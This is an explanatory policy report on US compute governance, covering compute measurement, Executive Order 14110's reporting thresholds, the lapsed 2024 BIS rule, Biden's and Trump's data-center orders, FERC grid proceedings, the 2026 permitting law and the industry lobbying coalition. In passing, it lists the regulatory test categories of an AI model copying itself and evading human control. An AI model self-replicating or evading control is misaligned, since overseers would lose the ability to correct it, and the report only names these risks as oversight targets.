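# The Coalition for Building US AI Compute and Its Effect on Compute Regulation

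## What compute is and how Washington first tried to oversee it

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation this equipment performs. From 2025, data-center developers, utilities, energy firms, AI companies and the Trump administration pushed for the rapid construction of compute in the United States, known as the buildout, and described the result as a national asset. A year or two earlier, some researchers had identified the same facilities as the easiest place for a government to regulate AI, and the Biden administration had begun to act on the idea. Whether the buildout leaves political room for oversight depends partly on how much the first attempt at oversight required of companies, which was fairly little.

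### How people measure compute

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by passing data through the model many times. This whole process is called a training run. It consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding, so engineers measure a run by counting its operations. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers that may have a fractional part.

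As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token of training text, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it afterwards takes about four more operations. A model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, slightly below the Biden administration's threshold of 10^26.

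Compute is measured in total operations for a training run and in operations per second for a machine. AI developers train their largest models on clusters, which are sets of chips connected by fast network links so that they can all work on one run. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a cluster of 100,000 has a theoretical maximum of about 10^20. At that speed, it would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the maximum, so the same work would take about a month.

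Utilities and construction firms instead describe a site by the power it can draw, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the 100,000-chip cluster needs around 140 megawatts. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so the conversion from power to compute changes with each generation. A county board that approves a 500-megawatt site therefore learns much more about the load on the local grid than about how large a model someone could train there.

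### Why researchers thought compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of the idea and the usual reference for its history. Its authors included OpenAI staff and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper compares compute with the other things a developer needs, chiefly data and algorithms, and finds that compute is much easier for a government to control.

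"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence," a 2024 paper, argues that compute is detectable because training frontier models takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable because a supplier can refuse to ship a chip or rent out a machine, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm once it leaks. It is also quantifiable, since chips have known speeds and a regulator can count them, and it comes from very few suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones that AI developers buy. A government can therefore influence nearly everyone who relies on these chips by influencing a few firms.

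Sastry and colleagues listed three things a government might do with this leverage. It could see who is training what, steer compute toward uses it favors (for instance by subsidizing academic researchers), and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. The list includes both subsidy and enforcement, and nothing in the original argument implied that building compute and regulating it were opposites.

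Sastry and colleagues acknowledged limits to this approach. The amount of compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Small specialized models can also be dangerous, especially in biology, and developers might split a run across several sites to avoid detection. Sastry and colleagues warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy, hold back useful work and concentrate power in whoever runs them, and they wanted regulators to leave small-scale computing alone. Their case is therefore strong for overseeing the few largest runs at any time, but weaker for keeping a dangerous ability out of reach for long once someone has achieved it.

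### Reporting, licensing and caps

Most proposals for using this leverage take one of three legal forms, which differ in how much they require of a company and how much power they give officials.

Under a reporting rule, a company must tell the government about a large training run or a large cluster, but it can go ahead the same day without approval. Officials learn who has the capacity to train the most capable models, where the machines are, and what the company's own safety tests found. They can use this information to decide whether to take other action, but the rule itself doesn't let them stop anything.

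Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains, deploys or operates above a set scale. Officials can refuse, delay, or attach conditions such as security standards, and a company that proceeds without a license breaks the law even if no harm follows. The United States has used licenses mainly for exports. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required them for exporting advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress.

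A more recent case shows how disruptive a license requirement can be. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a license before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic took two models offline, and Commerce fully reversed the order within weeks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026).

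A compute cap sets a legal limit on the amount of compute that anyone may use or install. It leaves officials less discretion than a license does because the limit is a fixed number, and it is the most demanding form for companies, which have to stop at the limit however careful they have been. The Diffusion Rule also included something close to a cap. Most countries fell into a middle tier with a ceiling on the chips they could import. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the ceiling could rise if providers met security standards and accepted strict reporting duties, or if the country struck a deal with Washington. The three forms are therefore easy to combine, and in this case providers could get a higher cap partly by agreeing to report.

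Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, and it stopped enforcing it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) notes that the department had not formally removed the rule from the federal code by mid-2026. The rule capped chips going abroad, but for compute inside the United States, the Biden administration went no further than reporting requirements.

### Executive Order 14110

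President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. Most of the order covers other subjects, from civil rights to the labeling of AI-generated content, but section 4.2 covers compute. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against theft and attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what they did in response. Until official testing guidance existed, this meant any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself. Owners of large computing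 clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location, and computing power, whether or not they developed models.

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. Because nobody can measure those abilities in a model that does not yet exist, Biden set provisional compute thresholds to apply until Commerce wrote its own. The thresholds were more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 for one trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. The biological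 threshold, a thousand times lower, addresses the objection that a small specialized model may be dangerous, but only in one field.

Biden also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The firms that rent out the chips would have been responsible for detecting such training, much as banks must detect and report suspicious payments.

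### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce met its deadline with a one-off survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90 days ran out, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent the mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. On 11 September 2024, BIS published a draft regulation in the Federal Register to make the reporting permanent. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) kept the main numbers but changed the definition of a cluster.

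| | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Proposed rule (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Mainly biological model | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Network links in the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
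| Location of the cluster | A single data center | No condition |
| Timing of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

The faster link speed would have excluded some loosely connected clusters. Removing the single-site condition would have broadened the definition, since a company could no longer escape it by spreading one cluster over neighboring buildings. Chip makers often advertise speeds that assume a chip can skip many of its multiplications by zero, which can double the figure. BIS wanted the lower figure, so it specified speed "without sparsity." It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, because counting the pair as one would have halved every total. Neither text specifies the numerical precision of an operation, however, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The same building might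 have fallen above or below the threshold depending on which figure its owner used.

Each quarter, a company over either threshold would email BIS its plans for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that dropped below the thresholds would keep confirming that for seven quarters. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

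The requirements would have affected very few firms. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. BIS expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, but said that updating the thresholds might limit the growth.

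The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information to judge whether American industry can supply the national defense. In the Federal Register notice, BIS justified the reports as a way to learn whether the government should "stimulate development" of advanced models, and whether those models were safe, reliable and secure enough for military suppliers to use. When it announced the draft, BIS cited both "furthering America's technological leadership" and limiting misuse. The first federal attempt to oversee compute thus already treated AI as a strategic resource, and its drafters saw no conflict between expanding the supply of compute and tracking where it was.

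Some safety advocates thought the draft too narrow. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked for wider quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers at the companies, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. The registry would have addressed a weakness in the draft, under which BIS relied on companies to come forward and proposed no independent count of chips to check their reports against.

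### Revocation, and what became of the rule

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Biden left office without a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Order 14110 is item 59 of the 78 listed in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), whose opening section gives reasons related to diversity programs, border policy and climate rules and does not mention AI. Trump also ordered his domestic and economic policy chiefs to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, told his advisers on science, AI and national security to also review all actions taken under Order 14110.

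None of this withdrew the proposed rule directly. BIS had cited three authorities for it, and Trump had removed one. The Defense Production Act, which Congress must renew periodically, was untouched, so the administration could have kept collecting the reports. The rule also stayed on Commerce's regulatory agenda for a while. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the spring 2025 agenda, which still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage" eight months after the revocation.

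That entry is probably left over from an earlier agenda, since agencies often carry old items forward. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three planned actions for BIS, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones, but none on reporting. The statement covers only the most important rules, so the omission does not prove that Commerce has dropped the proposal. Most likely, the proposal lapsed without anyone formally deciding to end it.

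Federal interest in advanced models revived in 2026. In June Trump ordered agencies to work with leading developers on testing them, and by early July officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in Statement's *US Tightens Rules for Advanced AI Releases* (2026). As reported, these efforts deal with finished models and who may use them, a later stage than the training plans and clusters that Biden's order covered. A one-gigawatt site full of H100s would have about seven times the computing power of the 2023 reporting threshold for clusters. The federal requirement to report such sites ended just as companies began planning many of them. The order behind the second review also commissioned the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which made building them faster a national goal.

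## How federal policy turned to promoting construction

The federal push to build compute began in the last week of Biden's presidency, six months before the AI Action Plan. Biden attached conditions to the help he offered, including several on the AI models. Trump kept the help, extended it to far more projects and removed the conditions. In 2026 the federal energy regulator and Congress began to write new conditions, but these cover who pays for the grid and who loses power in a shortage, not the models companies train.

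### Biden's offer of federal land

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on 14 January 2025. A very large data center needs land, permits and power, and the federal government could help with all three. Biden told the Defense and Energy Departments to look for at least three sites each on land they manage, and to lease them through open competition to companies that would build "frontier AI data centers" there.

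The order defines a frontier AI data center as one that could train, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its day. Executive Order 14110 had used fixed counts of operations. The 2025 definition adjusts as the technology advances, but officials must judge what counts as the state of the art.

Biden was also trying to speed up construction, and he set a tight timetable. The departments had until 28 February to pick sites and until 31 March to invite bids. Bidders then had at most 30 days to respond, and the departments were to name winners by 30 June. The leases would set a target of starting construction by January 2026 and running at full capacity by the end of 2027. Biden also told agencies to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, and to prepare one general environmental study of AI data centers so that the review of each site could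 be shorter.

In return, a company would have to accept many terms, several of which would have given the government information about its models. Each bidder had to describe the frontier training it planned to do at the site. The winner had to follow federal standards for protecting the facility and any model weights in it from theft and attack. It also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a testing office in the Commerce Department, to work together on evaluating models that it developed, ran or stored there. Companies reported the results of their own tests under Executive Order 14110, but under this agreement government staff would have taken part in the testing. A leaseholder also had to report who was investing in the site and in the models, and the departments could exclude investors on security grounds.

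The company would also have to secure enough new clean generation to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour. This is much stricter than matching it over a year, which a company can do by buying surplus solar power at noon and running on gas at night. Clean generation included nuclear power and gas plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The company would pay all costs, including new transmission lines, the agencies' environmental reviews, eventual demolition, and rent at market value. It would have to buy some American-made chips or help qualify them for its use, and plan for renting spare computing capacity to startups.

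The order's labor provisions were weaker. Biden asked the departments to consider, when choosing among bids, whether a company planned to pay prevailing wages, hire apprentices and sign project labor agreements, which are union contracts that set the terms for a whole construction job. A company without such plans could still win if its bid was strong in other ways.

The conditions had two large gaps. First, the departments had to impose them only as far as the law allowed and as far as they judged that each served defense, security or the public interest, so they could drop some. Second, the conditions applied only to companies that took federal land. A developer with a private site in Virginia or Texas had no obligations under this order, however large its cluster. Biden was offering land in exchange for accepting the conditions, so the order's value as oversight depended on how much companies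 wanted the land.

### The Action Plan and Executive Order 14318

Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a data-center venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, on his second day in office, but he left Biden's land order in force for six months. He issued his own policy on 23 July 2025, in a plan and an executive order.

The AI Action Plan groups more than 90 federal actions into three pillars, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025): innovation, building AI infrastructure in the United States, and diplomacy and security. The infrastructure pillar calls for faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power projects. It also calls for more federal land, a larger grid, and training for the electricians and other workers needed for the buildout.

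The plan still covers security and testing. It calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, and it recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, evaluate advanced models for national-security risks. But it doesn't make either security or testing a condition of getting land or a permit, so a company could accept help with construction and decline the testing.

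Such a plan has no legal force by itself, but Trump put much of the permitting part into effect through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The order covers "data center projects", meaning facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, and the equipment they depend on, such as transmission lines, gas turbines, chips and network switches. A project qualifies for help if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it.

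A facility must exceed 100 megawatts to count as a data center project, so a 60-megawatt data center falls outside the definition even if it costs $2 billion. Every AI data center that fits the definition also passes the load test, and its owner does not have to prove anything about spending. The $500 million test matters for suppliers, such as a factory that makes transformers and draws little power.

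Qualifying projects can get several kinds of help:

- **Money.** Commerce was to start a program of financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The order appropriates nothing, and a president can't create a tax break alone, so the program depends on funds and powers that Congress has already provided.
- **Lighter environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major actions before they take them. Trump told agencies to find or create categorical exclusions, which are classes of action that an agency has judged normally harmless and can approve without a full study. He also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA. On a $10 billion site, that would allow almost $5 billion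 in federal loans without a review of the loans.
- **Faster permits.** Agencies may put projects on a public dashboard with a schedule for each review. The Environmental Protection Agency was to revise its rules under the main air, water and toxic-waste laws, and wildlife agencies were to consider ten years of typical construction work in one consultation.
- **Land.** The Interior and Energy Departments were to offer sites after consulting industry, and the Defense Department was to lease land on military bases by competition. The order also directs developers toward polluted industrial sites that the government wants back in use.

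NEPA applies only when a federal agency acts, by providing money, land or a permit. A data center on private farmland with local zoning approval may never need a NEPA review, unless a federal agency becomes involved, for example because the project fills a wetland. The order therefore does most for sites on federal land, projects with federal money, and the pipelines and power lines that serve data centers.

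### What Trump dropped

Trump revoked Biden's land order in one sentence of Executive Order 14318 and gave no reason. The table compares the two, condition by condition.

| | Executive Order 14141 (Biden, January 2025) | Executive Order 14318 (Trump, July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Data centers able to train near the state of the art, on federal land | AI data centers above 100 MW and their suppliers, on any land |
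| Security of site and model weights | Federal standards written into the lease | No general requirement; military sites subject to "security and force protection considerations" |
| Evaluation of models | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Training plans | Described in the bid | None |
| Investors | Reported to the government, which could exclude some | None |
| Power supply | New clean generation, matched hourly | No condition; help for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
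| Costs | Company pays all, including grid and reviews | Possible loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Labor | Wages, apprentices and union agreements weighed in selection | None |
| American-made chips | Buy a share, or help qualify them | None; chip factories can qualify for help |
| Access for startups | Plan to rent out spare capacity | None |
| Environmental review | General study first, then shorter site reviews | New exclusions, and a presumption against review of partial funding |

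Both presidents wanted shorter reviews, and Biden, like Trump, told agencies to use any existing exclusions. But Biden would have required developers to add clean generation, whereas Trump's list of eligible power equipment includes coal and gas and omits wind and solar.

Revoking Executive Order 14141 had a limited practical effect. The Energy Department announced its choice of four sites on 24 July 2025, the day after Trump revoked the order, so no developer there had yet signed a lease on Biden's terms. Even if the order had fully succeeded, it would have covered perhaps six sites in an industry that builds mostly on private land. The greater loss was the order's method, which let the government speed up construction and learn about the resulting models through a single deal. The order was revoked before it could show whether companies would accept such a deal.

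The four sites are the Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. All four belong to the department's nuclear complex and have large areas of controlled land. The department chose them from a list of 16 sites that it published in April 2025. It planned to select developers through a separate solicitation at each site, so its July announcement did not settle who would build or on what terms.

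### The same buildings under two policies

Executive Order 14110 made companies report large computing clusters, and Executive Order 14318 helps companies build large data centers. The first order set its threshold in operations per second and the second in megawatts, but the two thresholds cover nearly the same facilities when converted to the same unit.

The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier example has a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, exactly the old threshold for reporting a cluster. It draws 140 megawatts, which is above the 100-megawatt minimum for federal help. Running at 40 percent of its maximum, it would pass the old threshold for reporting a model in about 29 days.

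Many of the sites that opened in 2025 and 2026 use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In the GB200 version, each rack holds 72 chips and draws roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts. Each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the same precision and accounts for about 2 kilowatts, including cooling.

| | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | 40,000 |
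| Power of that cluster | 140 MW | 80 MW |
| Theoretical maximum of a 100 MW site | 7 × 10^19 | 1.25 × 10^20 |
| Time for a 100 MW site to do 10^26 operations, at 40% use | About 40 days | About 23 days |

A site using H100s could meet the fast track's 100-megawatt minimum and still fall a little below the old reporting threshold. A site using Blackwell chips reaches that threshold at 80 megawatts, so any 100-megawatt site that links all its Blackwell chips into one cluster would have had to report. Later, more efficient chips will widen the gap between the two thresholds as long as the fast-track minimum stays at 100 megawatts.

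The 2023 order counted only clusters with fast network links, while Trump's order also covers sites that mainly answer users' requests, where the chips can work in smaller groups. The 2023 order would therefore not have covered some of the buildings that are now fast-tracked.

The permitting fast track gives federal officials some of the information that a reporting rule would. They learn where a project is, who is sponsoring it and how much power it needs, and they may publish its permit schedule. They don't learn how many chips it holds, how the chips are connected, who keeps the model weights or what the company's safety tests found. If the government wanted that information, it would already know whom to ask, at least for projects that had sought its help.

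### Connecting large loads to the grid

Data centers need electricity as well as permits, and for many developers the wait for a grid connection is the longest delay. States regulate retail electricity and local power lines, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates transmission between states. A large data center is a retail customer that may connect directly to the transmission system, so both levels of government can claim jurisdiction over it.

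On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to propose that FERC set national rules for connecting large loads to transmission lines. He asked for final action by 30 April 2026. Two weeks before that deadline, the commission put off its decision until June, according to the *FERC Docket Tracker* kept by ACEG, a group that campaigns for more transmission.

On 18 June 2026, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees. These organizations run the transmission system and wholesale power markets over much of the country. The largest, PJM, covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, including the cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. FERC gave each operator 60 days to defend its existing tariff, the rulebook that sets its prices and terms, or to propose changes. It named five subjects:

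- quicker studies of new connections
- protection of other customers from the costs, and openness about what transmission costs are
- rules for data centers built beside their own power plants
- new kinds of service for customers who can cut their use when the grid is short
- joint studies of a large load and the power plant that will serve it

The operators also had 30 days to explain how they would find enough generation for everyone.

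In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested treating a new commercial or industrial customer as a large load if its peak demand at one site was at least 50 megawatts. Wright had proposed a threshold of 20 megawatts. Both figures are below the 100-megawatt threshold in Trump's permitting order, so the grid rules would apply to many data centers that the permitting order does not cover.

Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders did less than the administration had asked. FERC declined to write one national rule, saying the six regions differ too much. The orders didn't themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They also left out the regions without a regional grid operator, which include much of the Southeast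 and the West. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC kept Wright's original proposal open in case it decides to act there.

In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power during shortages to large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation. FERC rejected it because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to discriminate among customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

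After an extension, all six operators answered in mid-November 2026, and all proposed changes. PJM would study new power plants and new large loads together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That is about half the present time, according to the most detailed comparison, by Gayed (2026) in the investment newsletter article *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. A customer could get power sooner by agreeing to reduce its use within five minutes of an instruction. PJM would suspend this service for 120 days after a customer's first failure to do so and end it after the second.

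Other operators concentrated on speculative applications. Developers often ask several utilities for power for one project, and households may have to pay if a utility builds for a data center that never arrives. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, would charge a nonrefundable $250,000 to apply and make customers pay for upgrades even if they never built the site. SPP, on the Great Plains, would limit the upgrade costs spread across the region to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million limit applies above 50 megawatts, so a 500-megawatt campus could pass on at most $50,000 per megawatt and would have to cover the rest.

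Four operators would also automatically cut power to customers with interruptible service when the wholesale price reached a set threshold. Gayed gives the thresholds as $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. Wholesale power often costs more than $25, so an interruptible data center in SPP might lose power on many ordinary days, while one in New England would lose it only when power was very scarce.

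None of this was in force in early December 2026. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so the first decisions are likely around mid-January 2027, unless it asks for more information. If it approves them, data centers will again face enforceable federal conditions, with penalties large enough to matter to a company. A data center that can shut down within five minutes and pays for its own substation would meet the grid operator's requirements regardless of what model it was training.

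### Permitting bills in Congress

A president can use an executive order to make agencies work faster, but the order can't change NEPA or stop people from suing, and the next president can revoke it. Supporters of the buildout therefore wanted legislation.

The House acted first, passing the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 on 18 December 2025. The bill, sponsored by Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, would narrow the effects that agencies must study under NEPA, give opponents 150 days to sue, and make it harder for courts to block a project over a flawed review. A year later Congress enacted a Senate bill instead.

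Senators from both parties unveiled that bill on 30 September 2026 and hoped to pass it in the weeks after the November elections, according to Law360's *Senate Leaders Unveil Project Permitting Overhaul*. The Senate passed the bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, on 19 November by 62 to 33. The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against, as CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* reported. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

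The act limits the scope and length of reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act and expands federal authority over where some interstate transmission lines go, according to Geman's *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (2026). It cuts the time for suing over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026), the same limit as in the SPEED Act. The shorter deadline may matter more to developers than the limits on reviews, because lenders hesitate to finance a pipeline or power line that a court could still stop years later.

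The act also makes it harder for an administration to cancel permits that have already been issued. Democrats and renewable-energy companies wanted this protection because the Trump administration had obstructed wind and solar projects. But it covers any permit holder, including a gas plant that serves a data center, so a later president would find it harder to slow the buildout by withdrawing permits.

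Geman reports that the act contains provisions to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, which is also one of the aims of FERC's June orders. Biden's leases for a handful of federal sites had included a similar term. This condition has been revived more fully than any other in Executive Order 14141, and it now has support in both parties.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, took another approach to the grid problem in his DATA Act, introduced in January 2026. The bill would exempt power systems from most federal electricity regulation if they serve new large customers and have no connection to the public grid. A data center with its own gas plant could then avoid both the connection queue and the rules that grid operators are writing for large loads. Its neighbors wouldn't have to pay for its transmission upgrades, but they also couldn't draw on its power in a shortage.

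The fight over the permitting act was mostly about the environment and tribal rights. House Democratic leaders said it "guts" NEPA and weakens tribal sovereignty and judicial review, and several tribal groups opposed it even after changes on historic preservation. Some Democrats wanted to wait until January, when their party takes control of Congress, and write a better bill. Democrats who supported the act replied that Trump wouldn't sign a much different one.

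The act's effect on data centers will depend partly on which power projects agencies approve. Portuondo (2026) reports in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Sheldon Whitehouse, the Rhode Island Democrat and one of the bill's four main authors, wanted it to produce more renewable energy, which Trump has resisted. The administration, the act's strongest promoter, expects it to bring $1.5 trillion in new energy investment. Groups that want to build quite different things had all lobbied for the bill, including wind and solar developers, oil and gas companies, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation.

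## Who is in the coalition and what each member wants

The pro-buildout coalition consists of the companies, trade groups, unions, investors and officials who press for faster construction of US compute. The groups that lobbied for the permitting act are a fair sample of it. The coalition has no headquarters or membership list, and its members work through several overlapping organizations. They all want more data centers, but they disagree about who should pay for the grid, where the power should come from, and how strictly governments should regulate AI models.

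### What the members gain and ask for

AI developers need compute to train models and to run them for paying users, so a shortage holds back their research and sales. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* that OpenAI plans a very large data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin. OpenAI wants power and permits quickly, and it argues in its policy papers for treating compute as a national asset. Its president, Greg Brockman, also helps fund a campaign for preemption, meaning federal law that would override state rules on AI models. A developer can want more data centers and still accept limits on how it uses them. Anthropic needs compute too, but it has given money to a group that favors stricter regulation, and several AI chiefs called in September 2026 for a slowdown in AI development.

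Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They use some of the compute themselves and rent out the rest. They mostly want a bigger grid and more power plants from Washington, and they want to keep their state tax breaks. Baumhardt (2026), in *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states*, cites an average of $294,000 in property-tax breaks this year per full-time employee at the top 11 tech-owned data centers in Hillsboro, Oregon.

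Data-center developers such as QTS and Digital Realty build sites and lease them out. They pay for land and construction long before they collect rent, so delays are expensive. They usually need a city or county to approve the site, and they have most to fear from a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building new data centers.

State regulators usually let an electric utility earn a set return on what it invests in plants and power lines, so a data center that needs a new substation can raise the utility's profits. Utilities want permission to serve large loads. They also want protection against the cost of building infrastructure for data centers that never open. Otherwise, their shareholders or their other customers, known as ratepayers, would bear that cost. Elizabeth Whitney, a lobbyist for cooperative and municipal utilities, described the aim as "an orderly structure" in an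 interview for *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge* (Cama, 2026).

Oil and gas companies sell the fuel for new power plants, and they want faster permits for pipelines and plants. Owners of nuclear plants can sell electricity to a single large buyer under a long contract. For example, Amazon has built a data center next to the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nuclear owners want settled rules for data centers built beside power plants, a subject of FERC's June 2026 orders.

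The investors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in AI companies; the Japanese group SoftBank; and the private equity firm Blackstone, which owns QTS. A data center takes years to repay its cost, so investors care how long a policy will last. Matthew Leggett, a lobbyist at the law firm K&L Gates, told Cama that investors need conditions to stay favorable "in a durable way". A permitting statute therefore suits them better than an executive order.

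Building-trades unions want the construction work. Trump's permitting order has no labor terms, so the unions have to bargain with the companies or with state governments. They mainly ask government not to stop construction. Kenneth Cooper, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), said that "blanket bans" would threaten middle-class jobs (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*).

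### The main organizations

The Data Center Coalition is the industry's largest trade association. Its members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, QTS and Equinix, but it took in only about $4.6 million in 2024. As opposition spread, it nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending from the second quarter of 2025 to the third (Miller 2025, *Data centers have a political problem*).

Since 2024 the coalition has also set up advertising groups in eight states, with names such as Virginia Connects and Connected Georgia. The coalition's president, Josh Levi, registered Oregon Connects in a filing dated 4 March 2026, the day the Oregon House voted to suspend one of the state's tax breaks for data centers for a year. The groups' advertisements are nearly identical across states. The Oregon version shows a family cooking, a nurse and a business owner, with a promise that data centers will pay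 their costs "so Oregon families don't".

Baumhardt found that North Carolina Connects spent nearly $370,000 on more than 740 television ads in about a month. The parent coalition reported spending a little over $250,000 on advertising in all of 2024. The groups don't disclose who pays for the ads, and the law doesn't require them to. Moore reports that their videos in five states have had nearly 54 million views on YouTube, and also cites polling in which three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near them. There is little sign yet that the ads have changed anyone's mind.

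Critics in Oregon dispute the ads' main promise. Juan Carlos Ordóñez of the Oregon Center for Public Policy, a left-leaning research group, said that companies committed to paying their costs wouldn't take hundreds of millions of dollars in tax abatements. Levi answered that the campaign explains how data centers operate, including their commitment to pay for the energy they use. Ordóñez and Levi are partly talking about different costs, since a company can pay its full electric bill while paying very little property tax.

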